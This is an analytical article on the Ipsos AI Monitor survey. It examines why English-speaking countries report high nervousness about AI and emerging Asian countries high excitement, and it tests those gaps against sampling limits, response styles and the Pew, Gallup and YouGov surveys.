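# Country differences in the Ipsos AI Monitor: nervous English-speaking countries and excited emerging Asia

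## Reading the figures: what Ipsos asks and how countries differ

The Ipsos AI Monitor is a yearly international survey of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI), published since 2022 by Ipsos, a Paris market research company. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults under 75 online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April (it states no upper age limit for India). People in the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries report the most nervousness about AI. People in much of Western Europe report little excitement, while those in China, India, Thailand and Indonesia report a great deal. The meaning of that gap depends first on the question Ipsos asked.

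### Two statements and an average

Respondents see a list of statements and mark how much they agree or disagree with each. One reads "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited", and another replaces "excited" with "nervous". In the first edition, *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ipsos introduced the list by defining AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". The excited share is the percentage who agree with the first statement, and the nervous share is the percentage who agree with the second. The net score is the excited share minus the nervous share, in percentage points.

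Because these are separate statements, one person can agree with both or with neither. In India, 79% agree that AI products excite them and 63% agree that these products make them nervous. The two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Indian respondents agreed with both. In Japan the shares are 47% and 31%, so at least 22% agreed with neither. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the company's summary of the whole survey, notes that in many cases the same people feel both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), a commentary on the British results, describes the world as almost evenly split between excitement and nervousness, which wrongly suggests two separate groups of people.

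The two shares also leave out some of what respondents answered. Each combines strong and mild agreement, which can hide how few people agree strongly. For another statement on the list, that companies should disclose their use of AI, Ipsos (2025) reported that 79% agreed, but only 40% strongly. Respondents who did not agree did not necessarily disagree, either. In the results that Ipsos (2024) published for Japan, 25% said AI products made them nervous, 54% disagreed, and the remaining 21% did neither, so Japan's low nervousness partly reflects people who stated no view. The statements also cover only feelings about "products and services". Someone may enjoy a translation app and still dread what AI will do to elections, but their answers would mainly reflect the enjoyment.

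In 2026, the 32-country average was 51% excited and 50% nervous. Ipsos gives each country equal weight, so Singapore counts as much as India, and it warns that the average is not a world total. Weighting by population would make the excited share much higher, since China and India have more people than the other 30 countries combined.

Averages from different publishers may not match either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University, puts the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products at 59% for 2025, while Ipsos' 30-country average for that year is 56%. Stanford HAI notes that it received Chinese data from Ipsos that may be missing from the published reports, but adding one country could not raise the 30-country average by three points, even if every respondent there agreed. Comparing countries directly is therefore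 safer than comparing them with an average.

### Two patterns in the 2026 results

| Country | Excited share (%) | Nervous share (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 26 | 67 | −41 |
| Great Britain | 29 | 62 | −33 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | −31 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | −31 |
| France | 33 | 49 | −16 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | −4 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | +16 |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | +34 |
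| Indonesia | 76 | 43 | +33 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | +16 |
| India | 79 | 63 | +16 |
| China | 83 | 40 | +43 |

The net score is a useful summary that ranks countries from gloomy Canada to cheerful China, but it doesn't distinguish a country with strong mixed feelings from one with few feelings either way. Japan, Thailand and India all have a net score of +16, yet Thai and Indian respondents are far more excited than Japanese respondents and about twice as likely to say they are nervous.

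The two shares are easier to understand separately and by groups of countries. "Anglosphere" here means the United States, Great Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and "emerging Asia" means China, India, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia. Ipsos does not publish means for these groups. The group means, correlations and gaps between groups below are the author's own calculations from Ipsos's country tables, with every country counted equally.

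Excitement is much higher in emerging Asia than in the Anglosphere or continental Western Europe, which hardly differ from each other. The mean excited share is 77% in emerging Asia, about 35% in the Anglosphere and about 39% in continental Western Europe. The four Anglosphere countries in the table average only 31%, but Ireland and New Zealand raise the group's mean.

Countries group differently on nervousness. The average is about 65% in the Anglosphere and about 48% in continental Western Europe. Emerging Asia, at 52%, is closer to Europe, but its countries vary widely, from 40% in China to 63% in India.

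Countries differ in both how nervous and how excited they are about AI, and a single scale of optimism obscures the distinction. France is as unexcited as the United States, but its nervous share is 15 points lower and just under the 32-country average. India is slightly more nervous than Britain, but its excited share is 50 points higher. Saying that "the West" is afraid of AI and "Asia" is not confuses nervousness with a lack of excitement.

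How excited a country is about AI is almost no help in predicting how nervous it is. Across the 32 countries in the 2026 survey, the correlation between the two shares is about −0.16, on a scale where −1 would mean that more excited countries are always less nervous and 0 would mean that neither share helps predict the other. The correlation was similar across the 30 countries in the 2025 survey, at −0.14, so the 2026 result is not a one-year anomaly.

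### How the pattern has moved since 2022

Ipsos carried out the first wave in November and December 2021, a year before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The client was the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting. Its press release, *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022), already put the contrast between countries in its headline. Ipsos asked about nervousness and whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, but not yet about excitement. Both gaps between countries already appeared in the answers, so ChatGPT did not cause them. In China 78% saw more benefits than drawbacks, and in India 71%, compared with 31% to 35% in the United States, Canada and France. Despite that low opinion, only 32% in France were nervous, compared with 52% in the United States.

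Nervousness about AI rose after ChatGPT came out. The average share of people who were nervous went from 39% in the first wave to 52% in 2023. *AI is making the world more nervous*, Ipsos' release on the second wave, reports that this measure grew the most in the 18 months between the two. According to Ipsos, it grew in every country with data for both waves.

| Nervous share (%) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
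|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 51 | 69 | 64 | 67 | 67 |
| Canada | 49 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 67 |
| United States | 52 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Great Britain | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 | 62 |
| France | 32 | 52 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| Germany | 37 | 46 | 44 | 46 | 41 |
| India | 53 | 58 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| South Korea | 32 | 44 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Japan | 20 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 31 |

The largest jumps were in Italy, from 26% to 50%, and in France. In the four Anglosphere countries with data for both years, the mean rose from about 51% to 65%. In seven countries of continental Western Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), it rose from about 37% to 50%. The gap between the two groups was 14 points before the jump and 15 after. Most countries have stayed near their 2023 levels since then, but Japan has risen slightly in every wave.

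Ipsos has changed how it describes the divide more than the divide itself has changed. In 2023 the company contrasted AI-enthusiastic emerging markets with wary high-income countries. That fits India and Canada but not South Korea, a rich country where 76% of respondents were excited that year. In 2024 Ipsos began to write of the "Anglosphere". The term fits the results, since the six English-speaking countries had the highest shares of nervous respondents, at 63% to 67%, followed by Singapore and Sweden at 56%.

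The label "Anglosphere" reached a wider public in June 2025. Matt Carmichael, the Ipsos executive who introduces the yearly reports, wrote that month that the Anglosphere was much more nervous than excited, while Europe was less nervous and had middling excitement. The Guardian used the word in the headline of an article by Booth (2025), *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds*, which also reported that excitement was higher in the largest EU economies than in the English-speaking countries.

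The part about nervousness still holds. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) again groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain as more nervous and less excited. The part about European excitement is already out of date, because the excited share fell by 8 points in Germany and 7 in France between 2025 and 2026. That left France level with the United States and Germany one point above Australia.

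Excitement also fell in the Anglosphere, by 8 points in Britain and by 5 in both Canada and the United States. This continues a decline in Britain (42, 38, 37 and 29 since 2023) and Canada (37, 37, 31 and 26). The American figures (36, 34, 38 and 33) look more like a return from one unusually high year. Changes in Asia were mixed, with excitement down 4 points in Indonesia and up 5 in South Korea.

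Nervousness did not rise to match the lost excitement. Britain's nervous share rose by one point in the same year, and France's fell by one. In Germany, the shares of people excited and nervous about AI products both fell between 2025 and 2026. Germany's net score fell only slightly, from −1 to −4, because the two declines largely offset each other.

Some apparent changes come from the survey itself. The share of Indian respondents who were excited rose from 65% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Ipsos conducted about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian interviews face to face in 2025.

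The list of countries also changes. The first wave covered 28 countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia but not Indonesia, Thailand, Ireland or New Zealand. China was in the published results for 2022, 2024 and 2026 but not 2023 or 2025. Since China is at or near the top for excitement whenever it takes part, including or omitting it slightly changes the average and shifts other countries' ranks. Older figures are best taken from that year's own report, because the 2026 PDF reprints earlier results beside the new ones and those columns get scrambled when the text is copied.

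### How large a difference has to be

Ipsos gives its online results a precision of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. It calls this range a credibility interval, which serves the same purpose as a margin of error. The range is slightly wider than the 3.1 and 4.4 points that the textbook formula gives for random samples of those sizes. In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 2,000 people in Japan, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States, and about 500 each in Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand and most other countries.

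The difference between two countries has a larger margin of error than either country's figure, because both samples have error. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is about 5 points for two samples of 1,000 and about 7 for two samples of 500. The same formula applies when comparing one country across two years, because Ipsos interviews a new sample each time.

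If the 2026 samples were the same size as in 2025, the falls in Britain, Germany and France are larger than chance would easily produce. The 5-point falls in the United States and Canada are borderline. The changes in Indonesia and South Korea are well within the margin of error and too small to support any conclusion.

Sampling error affects the rankings most. The difference between Canada's 26% and Britain's 29% is too small to show that Canadians are less excited, and the order of India, Thailand and Indonesia, which are within three points of each other, could easily change if the survey were repeated. In the middle of the 2025 table, six countries, from Japan to Argentina, had excited shares between 43% and 46%, so a country could move five places without any change in opinion. The gaps of about 40 points between emerging Asia and the Anglosphere on excitement, and about 17 points between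 the Anglosphere and continental Western Europe on nervousness, are far too large to be explained this way. But the margin of error covers only the chance involved in selecting respondents from the people Ipsos could have interviewed. It does not account for how those people differ from the wider population, and Ipsos says its samples represent the general adult population in some countries but are more urban, educated or affluent in others.

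## Checking the samples: who answers in each country

Ipsos divides the 32 countries in the 2026 survey into two groups. Seventeen, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, have representative samples, which Ipsos says reflect the general adult population under 75. The other 15 have connected samples, whose respondents Ipsos says are more urban, more educated and/or more affluent than their country's population. This group includes China, India, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia, so every figure for emerging Asia describes a better-off part of the country.

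The connected samples average 63% excited and the representative samples 40%, by the author's calculation from the 2026 tables. Emerging Asia accounts for some of the difference, but the other ten connected samples average about 56%. Nervousness is about 50% in both groups.

The 23-point gap may not come from the samples, because sample type overlaps heavily with national income. Most representative samples come from rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, and most connected samples come from middle-income countries, where many people are not. If people in middle-income countries really are more excited about AI, the two averages would differ even with perfect samples. The equal nervousness also counts against the simplest sampling explanation, that panel members in poorer countries like AI more and fear it less. If that were true, nervousness would be lower in the connected samples,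 unless some other bias raised it.

### What weighting can repair

Ipsos weights each country's answers so that the sample matches the census. If the share of people over 55 in the sample is half their share of the population, each of their answers counts twice. This works when the older people in the sample think like those outside it. In Indonesia, though, a retired engineer in Jakarta who answers surveys on a phone may have to stand in for a farmer of the same age who doesn't own one. Giving the engineer's answers more weight doesn't correct for any difference between their opinions.

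Weighting can't correct for groups that are missing from a sample, and it helps little when a group has very few respondents. If 10 respondents out of 500 came from a group that makes up 40% of the population, each would have to count 20 times, and those 10 people would determine 40% of the result. People missing from online panels also differ from the rest of the population in several ways at once. *Most adults across 24 countries are online* (2025), an analysis by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that in most countries people with lower incomes or less education were less likely to be online almost constantly.

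Castorena, Lupu and colleagues, in *Online Surveys in Latin America*, found high levels of bias in online samples, even in countries where internet access is widespread. Weighting the answers afterwards did little to reduce this bias. Choosing panel members to match a target population worked better, but the gains were small, partly because survey companies had too few panel members from lower socioeconomic groups to draw on, whatever method they used.

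A second study, *Representativeness in remote methods* (Collins et al., 2024), compared 31 survey samples from nine lower-income countries. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Remote Survey Methods Brief* (2024), which summarises the work, random-dial phone surveys and surveys that recruited through social media both reached far too many city dwellers. Weighting nearly fixed this for the phone surveys but did nothing for the social media ones. This result applies only loosely to Ipsos, because people recruited through social media differ from members of a survey panel. The Latin American study is closer to Ipsos in method, but it doesn't cover the region that matters most here.

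The two studies show that census weights don't justify treating Ipsos' 76% for Indonesia as a figure for all Indonesians, though neither shows whether the bias raises or lowers results on questions about AI.

### Countries that break the pattern

South Korea has a representative sample, and only 7% of its adults never use the internet. Yet 74% of its respondents are excited, within a few points of Indonesia and Thailand. A high excited share can therefore occur without a connected sample, though this doesn't prove that the other countries would look the same with better samples.

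Ireland and Israel are the reverse cases, with connected samples but excited shares of only 43% and 39%. Both countries are rich, so the connected part of the population is probably large and the label may matter less there than in India. Ireland's share is still 14 points above Britain's 29%, and its sample could explain some of the gap. Any such effect would also inflate the Anglosphere average.

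Argentina and Chile are a closer match because they are neighbours with broadly similar incomes. In Argentina, which has a representative sample, 43% of respondents are excited, compared with 47% in Chile, which has a connected one. With about 500 interviews in each country, this difference is well within the margin of error. The Latin American findings make the similar results weaker evidence that sample type hardly matters. If online panels in the region are biased even where most people are online, Argentina's sample may resemble Chile's more than their labels suggest.

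These exceptions mean that sample type can't be the whole explanation. Estimating how much it inflates a particular country's figure takes some arithmetic.

### How far the missing people could lower the figure

Suppose a country has two kinds of adults: those whom the panel describes well, and everyone else. The national excited share is then

national share = s × C + (1 − s) × R

where s is the connected part of the population, C is its excited share, and R is the excited share among everyone else. Ipsos measures C. The other two are unknown, but R cannot be lower than zero, and that sets a floor.

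For Indonesia, C is 76%. If half the population is connected, the national share is at least 0.5 × 76 = 38%, even if no other Indonesians are excited. That is above the 33% in the United States. If only 30% are connected, that group contributes about 23 points, and R would have to be about 15% for Indonesia to match the United States. The break-even value of s is 33 ÷ 76, or about 0.43. Above that value, Indonesia stays ahead whatever the rest of the population thinks. The break-even value is about 0.42 for India and about 0.40 for China, because their excited shares are slightly higher.

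| Indonesia's national excited share (%) | R = 0 | R = 15 | R = 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.30 | 23 | 33 | 49 |
| s = 0.35 | 27 | 36 | 51 |
| s = 0.50 | 38 | 46 | 57 |
| s = 0.70 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

No one publishes a figure for s, but data on internet use give a rough range. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) reports that 35% of Indonesian adults were online almost constantly in early 2025, another 34% were online several times a day, and 18% never used the internet. If only the near-constant users resemble Ipsos' panel, s is 0.35. If those online several times a day also resemble it, s is about 0.7. The same two definitions give 0.19 and 0.50 for India, where 36% of adults were not online at all. Pew's survey didn't cover China, Thailand or Malaysia, so s is a guess for those countries.

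In both Indonesia and India, the break-even value falls inside the range, so the floor alone does not settle whether they lead the United States. At the low end, Indonesia would be level with the United States if about 10% of its less connected adults were excited. In India, with s at 0.19, the figure would be about 22%. Each country keeps its lead at the low end only if R is above its break-even value.

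The formula also assumes that C is right. People who sign up for online surveys may like technology more than equally urban and educated people who don't. In that case, C is too high, and so are all the results in the table.

### What less connected people think of AI

The best guide to R comes from surveys that reach people offline and compare groups within a country. Pew did this in 2025 with face-to-face interviews in Indonesia and India. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Ipsos words its question differently, so Pew's percentages cannot go straight into the formula, but the differences between groups show whether R is higher or lower than C.

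They point to a lower R. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited. In Greece, which has one of the widest gaps, 52% of those online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of near-constant users. In about half of the 25 countries, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned. Excitement also varied with familiarity with AI. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

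If the less connected are half as likely to be excited, as in the South Korean comparison, R for Indonesia would be 38% (the last column of the table). The national share would be between 51% and 65% for s from 0.35 to 0.7. Indonesia would still lead the United States, but by 18 to 32 points instead of the 43 in Ipsos' figures. This range is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the assumption of halving comes from a different question in one rich country.

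R could also be much lower because many people haven't heard of AI, rather than because they dislike it. Poushter and colleagues report that 43% of Indonesians had heard nothing about AI. In India, 35% had heard nothing and another 19% gave no answer. In several countries, people with less education or less time online were also less likely to say how they felt. Someone who has never heard of AI has little reason to say that AI products are exciting. If only the 54% of Indonesians who had heard at least a little about AI felt as Ipsos' respondents do, and nobody else was excited, the national share would be about 41%. The same calculation for India, where 46% had heard at least a little, gives about 36%, barely above the American figure. Pew's interviews took place about a year before Ipsos' 2026 survey, and awareness has probably grown since.

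To match the Indonesian panel, 76% of connected Americans would have to be excited. According to Pew Research Center, 41% of American adults are online almost constantly. If 76% of them were excited, they would account for 31 of the 33 percentage points in the American figure, and only about 3% of other Americans could be excited. The match would be impossible if near-constant users made up more than 43% of Ipsos' American sample, which is likely in an online survey. Comparing the Indonesian panel with similarly connected Americans would therefore narrow the gap but could hardly close it. This is stronger evidence than the floor because it doesn't require a guess about rural Indonesians.

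Gallup, another American polling company, may provide better figures for the less connected. It is measuring AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in 2026, according to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

### People who agree with everything

Even a perfect sample would not remove acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with statements, so if acquiescence is more common in India than in Britain, Indian respondents will report more excitement than British ones even when both feel the same.

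Acquiescence tends to be higher in poorer countries, which matters when comparing emerging Asia with the English-speaking countries. He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues (2014), in *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys*, built an index of it from large international surveys on topics from family life to school mathematics. They counted how often people agreed with unrelated statements and, in some surveys, with statements worded in opposite directions. Countries' scores correlated at −0.55 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 30% of the variation between countries.

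Survey response styles differ among Asian countries. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) describes an earlier study of 26 countries in which Japan had the lowest acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Chinese respondents showed a medium level and often chose middle answers, while those in India and Malaysia favoured the ends of the scale. Northern and Western Europeans agreed relatively little. Japan's low figures for both excitement and nervousness fit this pattern, so its apparent calm may partly reflect how people there answer surveys.

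Ipsos' two statements allow a rough check. The smallest possible share who agreed with both is the amount by which the two figures add up to more than 100%, which is 42% in India. The largest possible share is the smaller of the two figures. Subtracting each of these limits from the excited share gives the range for people who agreed that AI products excite them but did not agree that the products make them nervous.

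| Country | Agreed with both (%) | Excited only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 42 to 63 | 16 to 37 |
| Thailand | 38 to 61 | 16 to 39 |
| China | 23 to 40 | 43 to 60 |
| Indonesia | 19 to 43 | 33 to 57 |
| South Korea | 14 to 40 | 34 to 60 |
| United States | 0 to 33 | 0 to 33 |

The share of respondents who agreed with both statements must be higher in India and Thailand than in the United States, because the lowest possible share in either country is above the highest possible American share. These figures don't show whether India and Thailand also have a larger share of people who are excited but not nervous, so in principle acquiescence could account for most of their lead over the United States. It cannot account for most of China's lead, because at least 43% of Chinese respondents were excited but not nervous, compared with at most 33% of Americans. Indonesia and South Korea are borderline.

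The net score removes some of this effect. Suppose 20% of respondents agree with everything, and among the rest 50% are excited and 30% are nervous. The survey will show 60% excited and 44% nervous, which overstates both. The net score is +16, fairly close to the +20 among the other respondents. Those who agree with everything add the same amount to both shares, which cancels out in the subtraction, but they still make up a fifth of the sample, which pulls the net score towards zero.

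The subtraction also removes the effect of acquiescence only if acquiescence raises both shares equally, and it may not. He and colleagues found that people in poorer countries are also more prone to give answers that others will approve of. Where governments and employers praise AI, that tendency would raise the excited share and perhaps lower the nervous one. If it did both, the two errors would add together in the net score.

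There is no standard correction to apply to each country. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. With agree-or-disagree statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour harmony and similarity with others. When people compared themselves with short descriptions of other people, it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance. A correction based on one kind of question could therefore make answers to another kind less accurate. One usual remedy is to include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, but "excited" and "nervous" are not opposites. Another is to ask people to rank answers in order of preference, which according to Harzing removed the differences in agreement altogether, because nobody can rank everything first.

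Acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement, also complicates the calculation for the less connected. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of attitudes to family and gender across Europe, cites earlier research showing that this tendency is stronger among less educated and older people, who are missing from connected samples. If Ipsos did reach them, some would agree that AI products excite them without holding much of a view, and R would exceed their real enthusiasm. The national excited share might then stay high but be a weaker measure of enthusiasm.

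People who agree with both statements may also have mixed feelings. A Thai shop owner can be pleased with an AI tool that writes product descriptions and worried that it will help larger rivals undercut the business. Ipsos interprets the overlap this way, and Pew's survey gives some support, because its respondents had to choose the mixed answer over two others rather than agree with two statements. "Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of Pew's 25 countries. Indonesians chose it more often than Americans, by 49% to 38%. But that 11-point difference is too small to explain why at least 38% of Thais agreed with both of Ipsos' statements when at most 33% of Americans did, and Pew did not survey Thailand.

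## Comparing other surveys: does the gap appear elsewhere

Pew's spring 2025 survey is a good check on Ipsos' samples because it covered 25 countries without relying on people who had volunteered for an online panel. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States. Interviewers met people face to face in the nine middle-income countries, including India, Indonesia and Brazil, so respondents didn't need a phone or an internet connection. Interviewers telephoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries. The American and Australian respondents belonged to panels that recruit by random sampling.

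The balances, means and correlations below are the author's own calculations from published country figures.

### Choosing between concern and excitement

Someone with mixed feelings can agree with both of Ipsos' statements. In Pew's survey they have to choose between mainly concerned, mainly excited and equally both, and will often take the middle answer, which leaves far fewer people counted as mainly excited. The highest share Poushter and colleagues found was 29%, in Israel. India's 16% in Pew and 79% in Ipsos can therefore both be right.

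Subtracting the mainly concerned from the mainly excited gives a balance that is easier to set beside Ipsos' net score.

| Country | Mainly concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | Mainly excited (%) | Pew balance, 2025 | Ipsos net score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | −40 | −31 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | −36 | −31 |
| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | −36 | −41 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | −26 | −33 |
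| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | −20 | −16 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | −18 | +33 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | −12 | −4 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | −12 | +16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | −3 | +16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | +6 | +34 |

The two surveys put these ten countries in a similar order, with a correlation of about 0.85. The four English-speaking countries are at the bottom in both, and South Korea is at the top. Indonesia is the clear exception. Indonesians answered Pew's questions almost the same way as the French, but Indonesia's excited share in Ipsos is more than twice France's.

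Question format alone does not seem to explain the differences in Indonesia and South Korea. People who told Ipsos they were excited but not nervous should tell Pew that they are mainly excited. On that basis, Pew should find at least 33% mainly excited in Indonesia and 34% in South Korea, but it finds 14% and 22%. India and Japan just reach their expected minimum of 16%. In all six countries with negative net scores, the share who are mainly concerned reaches the equivalent minimum.

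For eight of the ten countries, Ipsos and Pew could be describing the same opinions in different formats. South Korea's shortfall is harder to explain, because Ipsos calls its sample there representative. The year between the surveys doesn't explain it either, since Ipsos' 2025 figures would still require 29%. Perhaps many South Koreans who mildly agree that AI products excite them also have some concerns, and so chose "equally both". That answer was more common there, at 61%, than in any other country.

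Indonesia has the same problem as well as a connected sample, and many of its respondents knew little about AI. 43% had heard nothing about it, but only about 5% gave no answer to the question about feelings, so at least 38% answered without having heard of AI. Their answers are weak evidence of enthusiasm or fear.

Because Ipsos uses separate statements for nervousness and excitement, similar nervous shares can hide a difference between countries. In Ipsos, 63% of Indians and 64% of Americans are nervous, but in Pew only 19% of Indians are mainly concerned, compared with 50% of Americans. Excluding the roughly 26% of Indians who gave Pew no answer raises the Indian figure only to 26%. Most of the nervous people in Ipsos' Indian sample were also excited, whereas at least 31% of its American sample were nervous without being excited. Pew's results therefore support the idea that nervousness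 usually comes with excitement in India but often doesn't in the United States.

Pew's data give much less support to the idea that people in emerging economies are unusually excited about AI. The mean share who are mainly excited is 16% in both its nine middle-income countries and its 16 high-income ones. Excluding people who gave no answer, the gap is only about one point. Mean concern is also similar, at 32% in the middle-income countries and 36% in the high-income ones. These figures don't cover China, Thailand or Malaysia. Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic, but it draws partly on Ipsos data, so this is not independent confirmation.

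Italy and Brazil fit the Ipsos pattern worst. In Pew's survey, Italians were as concerned as Americans, at 50%, but in Ipsos' 2023 wave the share who were nervous was 13 points lower in Italy than in the United States. Pew found that 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned and only 10% mainly excited, and the excited share was the same in the United States. Yet GZERO Media (2026) reported on another international survey in which Brazilians were among the most likely to think AI would make society better, behind people in Nigeria, Vietnam and India.

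The age of respondents may be part of the reason. In Brazil 60% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. In Italy the figures were 58% and 34%. The gap between these age groups in the United States was only 7 points. A panel with too few older people, or with older people who were unusually keen on AI, would therefore make Brazil and Italy look less concerned without changing the American result much.

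### Letting people name several feelings

In late 2025, Gallup interviewers tried a forced choice like Pew's, asking 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Lau and Nugroho report that participants resisted the choice. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant was not very worried personally but feared for people early in their careers, and others distinguished between AI today and what it might become. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

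That brings Gallup closer to Ipsos' format and also leaves it open to acquiescence. The test interviews show that a forced choice loses information, but there are far too few of them to show whether it loses more in some countries than in others.

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, but that people in Western countries express high levels of worry. Results from Pew's own 37-country survey, published the same month, look almost like the reverse. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In the median country, 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited.

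The two surveys' lists of countries may differ, but the question wording could produce much of the contrast by itself. Someone who is hopeful about AI but slightly more worried would report both feelings if asked about each separately. Under Pew's wording, the same person may be counted only as "more concerned than excited", and the results would not show the hope.

Gallup also designed its questionnaire so that people who have never heard of AI skip the questions about attitudes. In a country like Indonesia, that could remove a large group whom Pew includes. Gallup's definition of AI may affect the answers too. An abstract definition, much like the one Ipsos used in its first edition, confused participants during testing, so the final version names particular tools and uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions. People who have just heard a list of useful things AI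 does may feel better about it than people asked about its growing presence in daily life.

Gallup and Pew agree that worry is high in richer or Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) includes a chapter on concern being "especially widespread in high-income countries". This supports high nervousness in the English-speaking countries, but "high-income" and "Western" are too broad to show that these countries stand out. South Korea and the United States are both high-income, yet they were at opposite ends of Pew's 2025 results on concern.

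Pew's median for concern was 34% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, but the 2026 survey covered 12 more countries, so the higher median doesn't show that concern rose. However, Lippert reports growing concern in some places. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed in both years, people also became less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

Pew's and Ipsos' results for South Korea moved in different directions. In 2025, Pew found that more South Koreans were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned, by 22% to 16%. By 2026, Israel was the only country where this was still true. Over roughly the same period, the share of South Koreans who told Ipsos they were excited rose by 5 points, which is within the margin of error.

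### English-speaking countries against Western Europe

The polling company YouGov compared only rich Western countries, which makes its survey a cleaner test of the Anglosphere pattern. In August 2025 it surveyed its online panels in Australia, Britain, Canada, the United States, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Nearly everyone in these countries is online, so differences in internet access between rich and poor countries can't explain the result.

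YouGov found that 25% to 28% of people in the four English-speaking countries expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain and 42% in Denmark. Every English-speaking country also had a larger share of people expecting more drawbacks than benefits (31% to 36%) than any of the five continental countries (14% to 27%).

Opinions of AI in general differed less. A third or more of people in each country were neither positive nor negative. In Britain and the United States, 25% were positive and 38% to 39% negative. Spaniards were the most favorable, with 37% positive and 21% negative.

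The two groups of countries also differed more about the future than the present. Between 16% and 27% of workers worried about AI's effect on their current job, with no clear divide between the groups. When YouGov asked about future careers, 33% to 36% worried in the English-speaking countries and 21% to 28% in the others. Among people under 30, the ranges were 40% to 49% and 23% to 38%. Nervousness in the English-speaking countries doesn't seem to come mainly from people who think AI is about to take their current job.

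Pew's 2025 figures show the same divide, but less clearly. In the four English-speaking countries, an average of 46% were mainly concerned about AI and 11% mainly excited, compared with 36% and 17% in six continental European countries (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). But Britain and Spain were equally concerned, at 39%, and Italy was as concerned as the United States. Italy's result is puzzling because Italians gave YouGov slightly more positive than negative answers about AI's effect on job security, with a net score of +6, compared with −56 in Britain.

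In the survey that GZERO Media describes, the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, but France came next, ahead of Britain and Germany. Three surveys besides Ipsos' put North America at or near the negative end. The evidence that Britain differs from its European neighbours is more mixed and depends on the question asked.

### When the question is about jobs

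A country's public can be excited about AI products and still expect AI to reduce jobs. Pew's 2026 survey asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. TechSpot reports that South Korea and Australia had the highest shares expecting fewer jobs, both at 76%. In Ipsos' survey, 74% of South Koreans but only 36% of Australians were excited about AI products.

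The United States came third, with 71% expecting fewer jobs, up from the 64% that Pew Research Center reported two years earlier, in 2024. The share of Americans who told Ipsos they were nervous about AI stayed at 64% over the same period, which also suggests that the two questions measure different things.

People in poorer countries were less likely to expect job losses, but much of the difference reflects uncertainty, so it gives only limited support to Ipsos' picture of optimistic emerging economies. In the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more and 25% were not sure. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected losses. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected gains than losses, by 27% to 26%.

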